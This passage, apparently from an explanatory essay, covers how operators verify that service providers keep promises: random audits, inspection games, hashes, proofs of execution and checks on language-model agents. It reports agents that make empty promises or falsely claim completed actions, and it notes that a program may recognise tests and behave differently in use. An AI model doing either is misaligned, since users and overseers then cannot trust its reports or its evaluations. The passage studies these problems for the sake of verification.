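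The method can also miss shirking. Pereira and colleagues designed it for environments where each action always has the same effect, so it checks only whether the provider is heading for the goal. In the running example, the shortest route to an analysis is to run the tool immediately. An observer who counted steps to the goal would give the provider no credit for checking the data first, and would find nothing wrong if it skipped the check. To detect the shirking, the observer needs to know how each action changes the probability of success.

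### Random audits

The operator can also inspect a few tasks at random. Suppose that an audit reveals whether the provider checked the data, that skipping the check frees it to do other work worth $30, and that it pays a $200 penalty if an audit finds that it skipped the check. If she audits a share q of all tasks, shirking gains the provider nothing when

q × $200 ≥ $30,

so she has to audit at least 15 percent of them. A good-faith provider pays no penalties, because the audit shows that it did its work, whereas a penalty for every failure would cost it an average of $10 per task.

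She can manage with fewer audits if she looks only at failures. A shirking provider fails on 20 percent of its tasks, so she must audit a share q of the failures for which

0.20 × q × $200 ≥ $30.

This requires her to audit 75 percent of the failures. But a good-faith provider fails on only 5 percent of its tasks, so she audits 3.75 percent of its work instead of 15 percent. She does a quarter as many audits because the likelihood ratio of a failure is 4. If an audit costs $40, the average audit cost per task falls from $6 to $1.50. Audits of failures would also expose a provider that drops tasks when it finds errors, which most audits of successful tasks would not.

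Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a related problem in finance, where one party knows its own income and the other can check it only at a cost. In the simplest form of contract, which fixes in advance which reports lead to a check, it is best to check only reports of low income. A lender follows this pattern when it accepts a fixed repayment without question and examines the borrower's accounts only if the borrower says it can't pay.

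Audits are especially useful when a provider can't afford large penalties. Suppose the provider can lose at most $60 on a task. Auditing every failure would cost a shirking provider only 0.20 × $60 = $12 on average, so the operator must audit some successes too. She needs to audit 37.5 percent of them, because

0.20 × $60 + 0.80 × 0.375 × $60 = $30.

In total she audits about 41 percent of a good-faith provider's tasks, at an average cost of about $16 per task. Without audits, she would have to pay a success bonus that left the provider with a profit of $100 per task.

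As with penalties, the threat of an audit has to be credible. Audits that deter all shirking never find any, so the operator will be tempted to save the $40. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Suppose she decides after each failure whether to audit, and keeps any penalty she collects. An audit is worth its cost only if the probability that the provider shirked is at least $40/$200, or 20 percent. Since a failure multiplies the odds of shirking by 4, that probability reaches 20 percent when the provider shirks on about one task in seventeen. In equilibrium, the provider shirks that often and the operator audits 75 percent of failures.

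She can prevent the remaining shirking if she binds herself in advance to audit slightly more than 75 percent of failures, for instance by paying an outside auditor to draw cases at random. As with reviews, the cases should be drawn only after the provider has finished the task. She also needs a log that the provider can't rewrite.

### Committing to a program and proving that it ran

A provider that is a computer program can fix its policy before it starts. It gives the operator its promise and a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the program. Even a tiny change to the program would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another program with the same one. In a dispute, the provider shows the program to an expert, who recalculates the hash to confirm that it matches and then checks the policy against ρ.

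With a fingerprint, the operator can check some things that outcomes don't show. If the provider with two offices had lodged a fingerprint in the morning, the operator could find out at which office its policy called for a report. A fingerprint can also show whether a provider draws lots after making each promise or already knows which promises it will neglect. The second check works only if the random numbers come from a source the provider can't predict or influence. Otherwise the provider could keep drawing until it got the result it wanted.

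Cryptographers have developed proofs of correct execution, which show that the provider actually ran the program, as the fingerprint alone cannot. The provider translates the run into a large system of equations that all hold only if it carried out every step correctly. It encodes the solution so that an error anywhere would almost certainly show up in a few randomly chosen checks, then sends the data for those checks as a short proof. The operator can verify the proof much faster than she can repeat the run. In a *zero-knowledge* version, she learns that a program with the agreed fingerprint produced this result from her data, but nothing else about the program.

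Such a proof can show that a failure was bad luck. If the success of a repair depends only on the data and the program, a good-faith provider that fails to deliver the analysis can always prove that the promised program fails on that data set. A shirking provider fails on 20 percent of its tasks, including 15 percent where the promised program would have succeeded, and it has no proof to offer for those. The operator can therefore charge the usual $200 only for failures without a proof. This still removes the gain from shirking, and a good-faith provider never pays.

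The main drawback of proofs is that producing one takes much more computation than running the program. If a proof required 1,000 times as much computation as a run, proving every task would raise the computing bill about a thousandfold. A good-faith provider fails on one task in twenty, so demanding proofs only after failures would raise its bill about 51-fold. Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative, in which a chip signs a statement of which program it ran, but the operator must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

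Neither method covers what happens outside the computer, so neither would help a patient who doubted a surgeon. A proof can show that a program processed a sensor reading correctly, but not that the reading was accurate or that a robot's arm carried out the program's commands.

A program that others can read may also make a promise credible from the start. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an example that Tennenholtz published in 2004. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program has the same source code and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting something else, since any change to the code makes the other program defect. The weakness is that the program would also defect against one that was just as cooperative but written differently. Later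 researchers designed more robust versions.

### Checking the promises of language-model agents

Agents built on language models write down their promises and leave records of what they do, so researchers can compare the two directly. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of agents in the computer game Minecraft, each holding information that the other lacks. One agent proposes a division of work, such as handing over planks for its partner to turn into a crafting table. Once both have settled on compatible work, the system records a commitment. The first agent is then committed to handing over the planks, and the second to doing the rest of the work once it receives them.

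The system then checks the game record to see whether the handover took place and whether the promised result followed. It stores the handover as an event, so the evidence remains after the second agent uses up the planks. A separate check determines whether the work accomplished the original task.

One experiment shows why the checks need to be separate. The task required a particular agent to do the crafting, and only one agent knew which. When Zhu and colleagues replaced that agent's reply with one that indicated the wrong arrangement, the agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and kept them all, but they never completed the task. In another set of runs, 2,198 tasks failed after the agents had formed a commitment. In 2,181 of these, the agents had faithfully carried out the wrong assignment, and the other 17 failed during execution. Someone who saw only the failed tasks might have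 blamed agents that had kept their commitments.

These checks treat a commitment as a promise to achieve a result. That works well in GenCoord's unchanging game worlds with reliable messaging, where little can go wrong by chance. In a less predictable environment, the checks would count an agent as having broken its commitment if it followed a good policy but was unlucky.

*Empty Commitments* checks promises as an agent makes them. One language model, without access to the agent's list of tools, picks out every promise of later action in the agent's reply. Fixed rules then compare most of these promises with the agent's tools. For example, an agent that runs only when the user writes might say "I'll remind you tomorrow." If the agent cannot schedule anything, the promise is empty, or infeasible under the probabilistic definition. If it has a scheduler, the rules check whether the agent used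 it in the same turn.

The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. Without tools, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters gave a faulty reply 45.9 percent of the time. They made a promise they could not keep in 37.2 percent of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, gave a faulty reply 4.4 percent of the time, although it was also the judge. When the smaller models had a scheduler, they gave a faulty reply 14.8 percent of the time. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details, they failed to call the scheduler for about 8 percent of the promises that required it.

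The checker flagged 92 percent of the replies that human annotators identified as faulty, but the annotators agreed with only 69 percent of its flags. Adjusted for these false alarms, the rate of faulty replies for the smaller models without tools is still at least 31.5 percent.

Telling the smaller models what they could not do lowered their rate without tools to 25.0 percent, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler. When the models rewrote the replies that the checker flagged, this removed nearly all the faulty replies in the setting without tools, according to the same checker. The rewrites never added a missing call, so the user got an honest refusal but no reminder.

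A scheduled reminder is easy to verify because the agent makes its decision when it makes the promise. Once the scheduler has the task, the agent's later choices don't affect the result. But the rules check only that the agent called a suitable tool. An agent that promises a reminder for nine in the morning and sets it for nine in the evening would pass.

### Limits of certification

A certificate is only as reliable as the model it is based on. If the certifier shares the provider's mistaken belief about how many data sets arrive without errors, it will approve a policy that succeeds only 90 percent of the time for a promise of 95 percent, and the operator will need a backup more often than she was told.

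Outcomes can reveal this kind of mistake. Detecting a true rate of 0.90 takes about 220 tasks, but if many providers run the same certified program on similar data, the certifier can pool their records. Twenty-two providers would supply enough evidence after ten tasks each, as long as chance affects each provider independently. Since they all run a known program, a poor pooled record would suggest a problem with the model.

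The program that a provider uses may also differ from the one that the certifier examined. A fingerprint reveals any change but not whether it matters, so even a harmless update would require a new inspection or a decision to accept it without one. If the program continues to learn, it changes all the time, and the certifier would have to examine the learning procedure and show that every policy it might produce still reaches ρ. If the certifier relies on test runs, the program may also recognise a test and behave differently in use.

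Disclosure can also harm the provider. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries in a territorial dispute. The first thinks the second's army is probably weak, so it offers little. If the second country's army is in fact strong, it will reject the offer and fight. It could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would never attack one of them on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. It would attack if it knew which place was weak, so the second country refuses the inspection.

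A provider may have similar reasons to keep its policy private. If the policy drops ordinary tasks whenever an urgent one arrives, a customer who reads it can label every task urgent. A competitor could learn which work the provider values most and how little it would accept for the rest.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only to a counterpart whose program rules out exploiting it. In their model, this makes every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold that player to. They acknowledge that current systems lack such abilities. Combining certification with zero-knowledge proofs would be less demanding. The provider would show its program only to the certifier, and the operator could then verify, without reading the program, that the approved version had run.
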